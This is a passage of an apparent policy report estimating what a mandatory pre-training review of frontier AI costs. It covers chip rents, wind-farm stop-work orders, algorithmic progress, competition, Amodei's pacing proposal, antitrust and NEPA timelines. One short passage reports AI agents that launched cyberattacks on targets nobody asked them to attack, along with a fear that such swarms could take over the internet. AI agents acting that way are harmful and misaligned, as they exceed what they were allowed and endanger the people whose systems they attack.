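A developer with no use for the chips could rent them to someone else, as SpaceX did in 2026. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, and Google $920 million a month for about 110,000. The two contracts together could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. SpaceX was still training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 when it signed the Anthropic contract, according to the share-sale filing quoted in Willison (2026). *SpaceX Reflection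 AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a third developer, Reflection AI, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029. In July, Meta was also discussing leasing computing power to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years.

Once a rival will pay to rent a chip, its owner loses that rent whenever the chip does something less valuable. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has drawn that conclusion from these prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Musk told engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offense.

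### Why other work may not pay the full rent

The SpaceX contracts are good evidence that AI developers will rent chips from one another, but much weaker evidence of what a developer could earn during a hold, because ending them takes at least 90 days. If a developer rented out its cluster on these terms, gave notice the same day, and received permission after 30 days, it would have to wait another 60 days to get its chips back.

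To rent out the idle chips, the developer would need a tenant willing to take them for a few weeks and leave at short notice. Short rentals were expensive in 2026, but those customers knew how long they could keep the chips. If the review had no fixed end, the tenant could lose the chips on any day, and cloud companies usually offer a large discount on capacity they can take back at any moment. A known end date would therefore reduce the cost of a hold even if the hold lasted just as long.

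Many developers would also need their cloud provider's permission to sublet. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. A provider with unsold chips has little reason to let a customer compete with it.

The design of the cluster also matters. SpaceX told investors that the Anthropic deal let it "monetize unused compute capacity", but *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that attributes the rental to technical problems. SpaceX had tried to link Colossus 1 to two other sites more than ten miles away, but signals took too long to travel between them. This delay, along with the site's aging network and several generations of chips, made Colossus 1 worth more as a rental than as a place to train Grok.

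This shows that chips poorly suited to training can still be rented out. By contrast, the owner of a frontier cluster held idle during a review has paid for a very fast network linking all 100,000 chips, and a tenant who only wants the chips to answer users' questions has little reason to pay extra for it. The best-paying tenant would be another developer with a large training run, but that developer might need a government review too.

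Moving to other work and back also takes time, because staff have to load different software, give a tenant secure access, check that everything works and later undo it all. Anthropic's capacity at SpaceX grew in stages through May and June 2026, and Anthropic paid a reduced fee until it had all of it. Suppose the reference cluster loses four days to switching and earns 80 percent of the rent on the rest. A 30-day hold then costs $52 million, compared with $34 million if switching took no time. A seven-day hold costs $26 million, only about a third less than the $39 million lost by leaving the chips idle, so looking for other work may hardly be worth it for a short hold.

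Finally, the law might forbid the other work. The Sanders-Casar bill's ban on "precursor" systems, for example, might stop a developer from serving its best existing model. Officials might also restrict experiments on a held cluster if they feared that the developer would train the model in pieces. Each restriction would push the net cost back toward $5.64 million a day.

One developer waiting for review can rent out 100,000 chips without much effect on the market. But if a pause applied to the whole industry and every frontier developer tried this in the same month, rents would fall, and the chips' owners would earn much less than 80 percent of what they had received before the pause.

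Nobody has published what a large cluster earns over a few weeks of unplanned subletting, so the 80 percent figure is an illustration. It seems plausible for a big developer with many users and a backlog of experiments, but it could be close to zero for a company with one cluster, no product and a lease that forbids subletting.

### Equipment with no other use

Two offshore wind projects give an idea of what a hold costs when the equipment has no other use. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered their developers to stop work the government had already approved. A half-built wind farm cannot earn money elsewhere during a hold, and the owners of the ships that install its turbines charge for waiting time.

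Empire Wind, off New York, belongs to the Norwegian energy company Equinor. The government issued the stop-work order on 16 April and lifted it 33 days later, on 19 May, according to Equinor (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the company was spending up to $50 million a week and had 11 vessels on standby. At that rate, the hold cost up to $236 million.

The order against Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, lasted from 22 August to 22 September, when a federal judge let work resume. Estimates of its cost vary with the source and with whose losses are counted. Insurance Journal's *Judge Rules Trump Cannot Block Nearly-Finished Offshore Wind Project* (2025) put the loss to Ørsted, the project's Danish developer, at $2 million a day. The judge used a figure of at least $2.3 million a day, WBUR (2025) reported, or at least $71 million over 31 days. In a prospectus for investors, Ørsted expected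 up to $15 million a week in additional capital spending on its half of the project, plus $10 million a week because the delay also held up Sunrise Wind, another of its wind farms, according to S&P Global. That would total up to $111 million for Ørsted alone over the same 31 days.

| Project | Length of hold | Cost the company stated | Cost over the whole hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire Wind | 33 days | up to $50 million a week | up to $236 million |
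| Revolution Wind, figure given in court | 31 days | at least $2.3 million a day | at least $71 million |
| Revolution Wind, Ørsted's prospectus | 31 days | up to $25 million a week | up to $111 million |

Ørsted's $15 million was additional spending, so the hold caused all of it. Equinor's $50 million was what the company was spending each week, and it would have spent some of that in a normal week of construction too. But if a ship waits in May, Equinor has to pay for it again when it does the same job later, so most of the money spent on waiting was probably lost.

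In July 2025 Equinor wrote down its US offshore wind business by $955 million, four times the highest estimate of what the hold cost. Most of that loss should not count as a cost of waiting, because the company attributed it to tariffs and to regulatory changes that had removed the prospect of later projects sharing the costs.

Empire Wind's hold cost more, relative to the capital involved, than a hold of the reference cluster would. In a statement on 17 April, Equinor (2025) put the project's book value at about $2.5 billion, so $50 million a week was 2 percent of it. If the reference cluster sits idle, the rent lost each week is 1 percent of its $4 billion price. If the chips earn 80 percent of that rent elsewhere, the weekly loss is 0.2 percent.

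The wind projects also risked losing their turn with the installation ships. Revolution Wind still had 20 turbines and a substation to install, and E&E News' *Offshore wind scores rare win in Trump era* reports that its specialized ships were due to leave for other projects at the end of the year. Such ships are scarce worldwide, so a few more weeks of waiting could have delayed the project by much longer than the hold itself. An AI developer faces a similar risk if its lease ends on a fixed date and another customer has already reserved the chips. A 30-day hold might then leave too little time for a 90-day run.

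On 9 May Equinor said it would have to abandon Empire Wind within days unless the government relented. The $2.5 billion was mostly sunk by then and should not have affected the decision. The company had to weigh the cost of waiting, with no end date, against the value of a finished wind farm. Giving up would also have meant repaying $1.5 billion in loans and paying suppliers termination fees. Equinor was negotiating with the government and had good reason to make its warning sound urgent, but after less than four weeks of waiting it was either close to quitting or willing to say it was.

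### Why a later start can need less computing

A wind farm needs as many turbines after a hold as before it. A training run may need less computing, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. If they double efficiency every T days, a run that starts D days late needs only 2^(−D/T) times as much computing. A run that would have taken L days then ends on day

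D + L × 2^(−D/T)

counting from the day it could have begun. For a 120-day run, a 30-day hold and a doubling time of 240 days:

30 + 120 × 2^(−30/240) = 30 + 110 = 140

The run ends on day 140 instead of day 120, so the 30-day hold delays the model by 20 days.

The idea goes back to *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona. The paper compares starting a long calculation at once with waiting to buy a faster computer. It assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's machine, a scientist who waits s months finishes after s + N × 2^(−s/18) months. Waiting leads to an earlier finish only if N is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26. A 41-month calculation finishes soonest if the scientist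 waits a year and then computes for 26 months, which saves about three months.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to AI. It considers a developer who wants as much useful computing as possible by a fixed deadline. Starting later leaves less time for the run but gives it better chips and methods. If progress compounds at a rate of g a year, the best length for the run is 1/g years. With the paper's 2022 estimate for hardware alone, that is about 3.6 years. Including better algorithms reduces it to 1.2 years, and including growing budgets as well reduces it to six and a half months.

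A held cluster can benefit from only part of this. Its chips are already in place and will be no faster in 30 days, so the gain has to come from better training methods. Sevilla and colleagues point out that developers can add new hardware during a run but may have to settle the training recipe more or less at the start. A developer waiting for review can therefore still adopt better methods, which it often could not do halfway through a run.

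Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which gives a current doubling time, T, of 230 days. The plausible range is wide, from two to six times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three published estimates, under which the computing needed for a given result halves every six, seven and a half, or eight months (about 240 days).

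| Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time T | Length of a 120-day run after a 30-day hold | Delay to the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 365 days | 113 days | 23 days |
| 3 times | 230 days | 110 days | 20 days |
| 4 times | 183 days | 107 days | 17 days |
| 6 times | 141 days | 104 days | 14 days |

If research sped up during 2026, T is now shorter, and a hold delays the finish by less. But for a 120-day run to start 30 days late and still finish almost on time, efficiency would have to double every 83 days. At Epoch AI's central rate, waiting makes a run finish sooner only if the run is longer than about 11 months, and Epoch's analysis suggests that developers have no reason to train for more than about nine. So a hold still makes any normal run finish later, though by less than the length of the hold.

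All of this depends on research continuing during the hold and on the developer being able to redesign the run. If researchers need the held cluster for their experiments and the company has rented it out, progress slows. Gains also come unevenly, and a given month may bring nothing that suits the planned model. The rules of the review matter even more. If officials approve one exact plan, with its data, size and methods, a better method found in the third week may require a new application. The developer would then have to either wait again or keep the old plan, in which case the 30-day hold delays the model by the full 30 days.

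If both conditions hold, a shorter run also saves chip time. In the 240-day example, the developer needs the cluster for ten fewer days, saving $56 million at the market rent. That reduces the cost of a 30-day idle hold from $169 million to $113 million. If the chips bring in more than about two-thirds of the market rent during the hold, that income and the saving together exceed the cost of the hold. At 80 percent, the developer comes out about $22 million ahead on chip time, though it gets its model 20 days late.

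Developers don't choose to wait a month before every large run, although they would if that account were complete. So either they can rarely meet all the conditions, or they think a 20-day delay would cost them more than $22 million.

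## What does a delay cost in competition with other developers?

A month's delay can cost a leading developer far more in lost sales than in idle chips. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, about 33 times the daily rent on the reference cluster. The share of that revenue a late model puts at risk depends mostly on whether rivals have to wait too. If they do, the developer keeps most of its customers, and the main loss is to the people who would have used the better model.

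### What a month is worth to the developer

The most detailed public figures come from documents Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed before it sold shares to the public in November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the company's revenue at $1,382 million for the third quarter of 2025, $11,555 million for the second quarter of 2026 and $16,956 million for the third quarter of 2026. A hold on the next training run delays revenue growth, but the company can keep selling its existing models.

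Between the second and third quarters of 2026, revenue grew by a factor of 1.467, or about 13 percent every 30 days. If a 30-day hold delayed all of that growth by 30 days, the company would earn about 12 percent less each day than it would without the hold. Based on third-quarter revenue, the loss would be $2.0 billion over the quarter, or $22 million a day.

This estimate is probably too high, because growth also comes from new data centers, sales staff and customers who find more uses for the models they already have. If only 8 percent of the growth depended on the delayed model, the company would lose about $169 million in revenue over the quarter, the same as the rent lost when the reference cluster sits idle for 30 days. But the estimate leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the delay and never come back.

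Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, since a company with fewer customers needs fewer chips to serve them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent. At that margin, $2.0 billion of lost sales would mean $300 million of lost profit. The actual profit loss would be higher, because research spending doesn't fall when sales do.

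Anthropic's customers could move a lot of spending to other developers. According to Rijo, about 250 of them had each spent more than $10 million over the previous year, and the customers it had a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold. Some could switch by pointing their software at another company's model, but those that have built their tools and tests around one model would have more to redo.

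Anthropic's third quarter suggests how quickly a developer can lose an advantage. Its revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's reading of the filing, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to rivals'. He writes that users disliked several Claude Opus releases, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and Nolan suggests these reductions may reflect competition from cheaper models. A developer selling an older model while it waits for permission would probably have to cut prices further.

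None of this isolates how long a model stays ahead or what share of its customers leave when a rival overtakes it, so any single figure for the value of a month's lead would be a guess.

The closest thing to an experiment came in June 2026, when a US government order took two finished models off the market. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order, received on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it had to switch both models off for everyone, when Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions without ever explaining them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

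The hold lasted about twenty days, most of them in the quarter when Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent, so it did no damage visible in the quarterly totals. But it was a mild test, because customers could still use Anthropic's other models and, as *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) recounts, the government soon restricted OpenAI's best models too. The lasting harm may be to trust, since a customer who has lost access once may want a second supplier. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Anthropic later warned investors that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation.

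Investors may react more sharply than customers, because a share price reflects many years of expected profits. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell about 4 percent on news of the slower quarter. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $40 billion. The news was about growth in general, and investors would learn much less about the company's future from a short hold with a known end.

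Anthropic could survive a month's wait. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover more than two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate. A start-up with one cluster and one planned model might have to raise money during the hold, with nothing new to show investors.

### When the delayed model would speed up research

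Developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, so a late model may slow the research that follows it. Anthropic told investors in its filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The published version of METR's study is heavily redacted. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement.

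It might seem that a 30-day hold would then snowball into a much longer delay. Suppose the new model would double the speed of research. With the hold, the researchers spend 30 more days at the old speed and do half the work they would have done with the new model. They are then 30 days of old-speed work behind, which is 15 days of work at the new speed. More generally, if a model multiplies research speed by m, a hold of D days sets later research back by

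D × (1 − 1/m) days

This is always less than D. A longer chain of models, each speeding up work on the next, doesn't change this limit, because a developer that starts 30 days late can go through the same steps 30 days later. The delay can grow beyond 30 days only if the developer also loses something else, such as customers, staff, funding or its place in line for chips.

Faster research makes each day of delay matter more. If the frontier moves twice as fast, a developer that is 30 days behind has twice as many doublings to make up.

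### Delay measured in capability

METR tracks progress by a model's "time horizon": the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. During a delay, the frontier therefore advances by a factor of

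2^(delay in months ÷ 3.6)

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in the frontier's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.27 | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 1.8 times |
| One year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Two years | 6.7 | 100 times |

By November 2026, public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. On this trend, a developer 30 days behind would have a model that manages tasks of about 22 hours, and a developer a year behind would have one that manages tasks of just under three hours.

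The table's figures are more reliable for short delays. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A change of that size hardly affects the 30-day figure, but it puts the one-year figure anywhere from 8 to 13 and the two-year figure from about 67 to 170, even if the trend continues. The horizons themselves are less certain. If the human times were off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

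These factors compare the frontier at two dates and cannot be converted into lost sales. The trend implies growth of about 1.8 times over three months, but Anthropic's revenue grew by 2.4 times in the second quarter and 1.5 times in the third. Customers also want work that the measure captures badly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

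A developer that waited two years could use better chips and the methods published in that time. Its first training run might close much of the gap with the frontier, and the resulting model would be more than a hundredth as capable as its rivals'.

### Who else has to wait?

Suppose a leading American developer is 20 days ahead of its closest domestic rival and 210 days ahead of its closest foreign one. The first figure is an assumption, and the second is based on Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap may have changed since then, though the best Chinese models were still some months behind in December 2026. Suppose also that each day of a hold sets a developer back a full day. This is the worst case, because better training methods can make up some of the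 time.

| Who waits | After 30 days: domestic rival | After 30 days: foreign rival | After one year: domestic rival | After one year: foreign rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 10 days behind | 180 days ahead | 345 days behind | 155 days behind |
| All domestic developers | 20 days ahead | 180 days ahead | 20 days ahead | 155 days behind |
| Everyone | 20 days ahead | 210 days ahead | 20 days ahead | 210 days ahead |

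If only the leading developer has to wait, a month is enough for it to lose first place. A one-sided delay could happen if officials reviewed one company's plan more slowly than another's, or if only one company had reached the compute threshold above which a law applied.

If every domestic developer waits equally long, they all reach a given level of capability the same number of days later, and their order stays the same however long the hold lasts. Customers looking for a better model cannot get one from a domestic rival, so the leader loses much less revenue than it would by waiting alone.

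The same pause can delay some developers more than others. Suppose Congress barred all developers from starting new runs for 30 days from a fixed date. The leader has its cluster ready and loses all 30 days. Its rival's chips arrive on day 20, so the rival loses only ten, and the leader's 20-day advantage is gone. A company that began its run the day before the pause might lose nothing. A review that holds each run for 30 days after the developer is ready would treat the leader and its rival more evenly, but it would still cost more for a company that has no other work for its chips.

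### Private loss and loss to society

When a customer moves to a rival, the delayed developer loses a sale and the rival gains one. Economists call this business stealing, and the loss and gain mostly cancel out for society as a whole.

Suppose a customer would pay $100 a month for the new model and get $150 of value from it. During the hold, the customer buys a rival's model for the same price and gets $140 of value. The delayed developer loses $100 of revenue a month, but if the two models cost the same to run, society is only $10 a month worse off.

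Now suppose that every developer waits. The customer keeps its old model, which also costs $100 and gives it $110 of value. Its developer loses no revenue, but society is $40 worse off each month. A hold on one developer therefore costs that developer a lot and everyone else little, while a shared hold costs developers little and everyone else a lot. Real developers would still lose some revenue in a shared hold, because a better model also attracts new customers.

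A company complaining about its place in the race is therefore describing a loss that society mostly does not share. Society loses by getting the benefits of AI later, and this is the best argument critics have against slowing down. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made that argument in a statement against the Sanders-Casar bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Castro called many of the worst risks speculative and wanted safety work to proceed alongside development.

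Most postponed benefits arrive eventually, so with a 30-day hold society loses one month of the new model's advantage over the old one. But someone who dies during a month's delay to a treatment never benefits from it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, has written that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later.

ITIF was responding to a bill that would permanently ban some systems, a much greater loss than a month's wait. Its argument about benefits applies to a pre-training review in proportion to how long the review delays training. Whether the harm prevented would justify the delay is a separate question.

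### If foreign developers do not wait

Castro also argued that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped, so a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risks. Anthropic gave its investors a similar but milder warning. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes the company's concern that stricter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster.

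The strength of this argument depends on the length of the wait. A single 30-day hold would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead, while a one-year pause would erase the lead and put the developer five months behind. Short holds can also add up. If a developer trained three frontier models a year, one after another, and each hold set it back by the full 30 days, it would lose 90 days a year to a foreign rival that never waited. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last a little over two years. If better methods reduced each setback to 20 days, the lead would last three and a half years.

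This assumes that the foreign rival's progress does not depend on the leader's. A rival that learns from American models and publications would slow down somewhat if those came out later. Chinese developers also need chips, and American export controls restrict which ones they can buy.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a small lead in models decides much. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead must be in, how large it must be and how long it must last. A country's manufacturing, energy supply and alliances also affect its strength, and it is not obvious how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. These are good reasons not to treat a loss of 30 days as a national defeat, but they are less reassuring about a delay of a year or more, which would make a tenfold difference on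 METR's measure.

### Amodei's call to slow down together

Developers have asked for something close to a shared wait. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown should begin.

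Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

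The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made such an agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

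Amodei asked developers to take enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not to leave clusters idle. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote. He thought a coordinated slowdown could provide the time needed "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

The first half of that claim fits the case where all domestic developers wait, but the second half is harder to defend. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. A delay of a year or two would use up that lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back. In a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not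 build the technology first. He proposed legislation with speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and wanted to keep the export controls while seeking an agreement with China.

Several rivals backed the September essay within two days. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported it. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too, while Hassabis thought the direction was right but some elements needed more work. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluations but said companies must also spread AI's benefits faster. Two days before the essay appeared, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had come out against slowing down, according to Parekh. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the essay fearmongering, although the head of the Ministry of State Security also warned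 that AI could threaten the Communist Party.

Other critics distrusted the proposal because it came from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. A shared slowdown does preserve the leader's position, as the example of equal waiting shows, so the leader gives up less by proposing one. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of the share-sale filing, the company will admit evaluators on its own and carry out the rest of the plan only once the whole industry joins.

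### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported their claim that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. If all four companies hold back better models, customers pay for worse ones and can't get better ones elsewhere.

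American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to improve a product too fast could well be such an agreement. The agreement need not be in writing, and customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, because the Court did not accept that competition itself was too dangerous.

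The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement. A company may delay a model on its own, and may copy a rival's safety practice because it thinks the practice is sensible. Public praise for an essay is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a private promise to hold a training run until a certain date. So the suit does not stop any developer from waiting alone, but it makes a private agreement to wait together riskier, even if the plaintiffs lose.

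Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request a ruse and suggested a way to structure the talks without an exemption. Most antitrust experts who answered a business group's question also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026).

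A mandatory review avoids most of this problem. Developers that wait because a statute requires it have not agreed with one another to wait, and courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

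## How long do NEPA reviews take, before and after the 2023 deadlines?

The environmental impact statements (EISs) that federal agencies finished in 2021–2024 took a median of 2.4 years. Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, but we can't yet tell from the published data whether it made agencies faster. Two years of idle chips would cost the reference cluster's owner about $4.1 billion in lost rent, slightly more than the price of the chips. A company that expected such a wait would delay buying them, so lost rent is a sensible measure only for short or unexpected holds.

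### What the official figures measure

*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020), a report by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversees NEPA, covers 1,276 environmental impact statements (EISs). Agencies published these in final form from 2010 through 2018 and followed them with a decision by June 2019. The council measured the time from the notice of intent, in which an agency announces that it will write an EIS, to the record of decision, in which the agency states its decision on the project. The mean was 4.5 years and the median was 3.5. A quarter of the EISs took less than 2.2 years, and a quarter took more than 6.0.

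The mean is higher than the median because some reviews took much longer than most, including one that took 21 years and one that took 25. Agencies finished about a fifth of the 1,276 reviews within two years. On average, they spent two years and eight months on the draft, a year and five months answering comments and preparing the final version, and five months reaching a decision.

Review time varies greatly with the kind of project. The Federal Highway Administration averaged 7.4 years across 124 EISs, the Forest Service 3.3 years across 299, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses gas pipelines and dams, 2.7 years across 34.

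The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) extends the series to 1,903 EISs and ends the measurement earlier, when the agency publishes the final EIS. The council changed the endpoint partly to match the 2023 deadlines and partly because matters unrelated to the environmental analysis can delay a decision. The median time between the final EIS and the decision was 2.8 months.

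| EISs finished in | Median time to final EIS | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 3.5 years | 21 percent |
| 2017–2020 | 3.1 years | 27 percent |
| 2021–2024 | 2.4 years | 39 percent |

The median time to a decision fell by a year, from 3.5 years in 2010–2018 to 2.5 in 2021–2024, and the mean fell by about eight months, from 4.5 years to 3.8. Comparing the old figure of 4.5 years with the new figure of 2.4 overstates the improvement, because 4.5 is the mean time to the decision and 2.4 is the median time to the final EIS, which comes earlier.

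The council prefers the median because a few very slow reviews distort the mean, and the median is the right measure of a typical EIS. The mean also matters to a developer with idle chips. Each extra day costs the developer about the same, so its average bill over many reviews would depend on the mean, which reflects the slow cases.

### What the figures leave out

Some agencies publish the notice of intent only after they have gathered data, consulted other agencies and settled much of the scope. Others require the applicant to supply environmental studies first. The Council on Environmental Quality's figures exclude this time, and the council warned in 2020 that extensive early work could make the measured review look short.

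A lawsuit can follow the review. Liscow (2025), in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, puts the median length of litigation at 18 months, even when the project's opponents lose. With a typical EIS and a typical lawsuit, the time from the notice to the end of the case is about four years. Work may go ahead during a lawsuit unless a judge stops it, but the project's owner risks losing the permit.

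The figures also exclude EISs that an agency withdrew, so they leave out a project abandoned after six years of review. They include any time a review was paused, such as a year when the applicant had run out of money, because agencies have not kept consistent records of when work stopped.

Very few federal actions need an EIS. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) puts the number of federal actions subject to NEPA at more than 100,000 a year. Historically, at least 95 percent fell under categorical exclusions, which are lists of routine actions that normally need no detailed study. About 4 percent needed an EA, and 1 percent or less needed an EIS. The EIS share looks closer to 0.1 percent, because the council's 1,903 EISs over 15 years come to about 127 a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of 100,000, though its count leaves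 out supplements and EISs that one agency borrowed from another.

There is no government-wide record of how long the shorter reviews take. The Council on Environmental Quality cites an average of 9.6 months for EAs that the Department of Transportation both began and completed in 2021–2023. That group excludes any EA that took more than three years and most slow ones that began late in the period, so the true average is probably higher.

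Better data have started to appear. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) analyzes more than 120,000 NEPA documents collected by a national laboratory. It was written for the Clean Air Task Force, a nonprofit that promotes low-carbon energy. Of the energy reviews in the collection, 91 percent were categorical exclusions, which take days or weeks. EISs took a median of 33 months for low-carbon energy projects and 21 months for solar projects. The figures for EAs are less consistent. One calculation gives a median of ten months for low-carbon energy projects, and another gives 421 days, almost 14 months, for a standard EA. Software extracted the dates from the documents' text, and many dates were missing.

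Review times vary widely even for small projects. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *NEPA Delays in Geothermal Exploration and the Categorical Exclusion Myth* (2026) covers 133 reviews of geothermal exploration on federal land, which had a median length of 105 days and a mean of 210. The foundation campaigns against regulation, but the gap between median and mean is similar in the council's data.

### The limits Congress set in 2023

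The Fiscal Responsibility Act, which became law on 3 June 2023, put the first deadlines into NEPA itself: two years for an EIS and one year for an EA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress* (2023), the council's regulations already contained the same limits, which a senior official could extend. The Act also gave a project's sponsor a way to enforce the deadlines.

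Under the text in the U.S. Code, the two years for an EIS begin on the earliest of three dates:

- the agency determines that the project needs an EIS;
- the agency tells the applicant that its application for a right-of-way is complete;
- the agency issues a notice of intent.

A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) stopped the clock for an environmental impact statement (EIS) when the Environmental Protection Agency announced that the final version was available. The government has since withdrawn that rule, but the statute still sets a deadline only for the document, so an agency can finish an EIS on time and leave the applicant waiting for its permit. The one-year deadline for an environmental assessment (EA) works the same way.

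An agency that cannot meet a deadline may set a new one "in consultation with the applicant", but does not need the applicant's agreement. Each extension should last only as long as the agency needs to finish the review, though the law sets no maximum length or number of extensions.

If the agency misses its deadline, the sponsor can go to court. A judge who finds the agency late must set a schedule of no more than 90 days, unless other laws require longer. The project does not win approval automatically. In the worst case, a sponsor waits two years, then waits for a court to hear the case, and then waits up to 90 more days for the EIS.

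The Congressional Research Service describes an early lawsuit in which the coal company Signal Peak Energy asked a federal court in February 2024 to enforce the two-year limit for its planned mine expansion in Montana. In August the judge ruled that the company had sued too early, because the agency might still finish on time or extend the deadline, and the delay was unlikely to do the company substantial immediate harm. The agency issued the EIS in June 2025, and the case ended. A developer losing $5.64 million a day on an idle cluster would have a better argument about harm, but it would face the same objection about timing if it sued before the deadline.

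### Work before the clock starts

All three starting dates depend on something the agency does. An agency worried about missing its deadline can ask for more studies before it declares an application complete or issues the notice. Using the earliest date makes this harder, but an agency can also put off deciding that a project needs an EIS. For EAs, there may be no public notice to count from. A notice of intent for an EA is optional under the Federal Transit Administration (2024) guidance for transport agencies.

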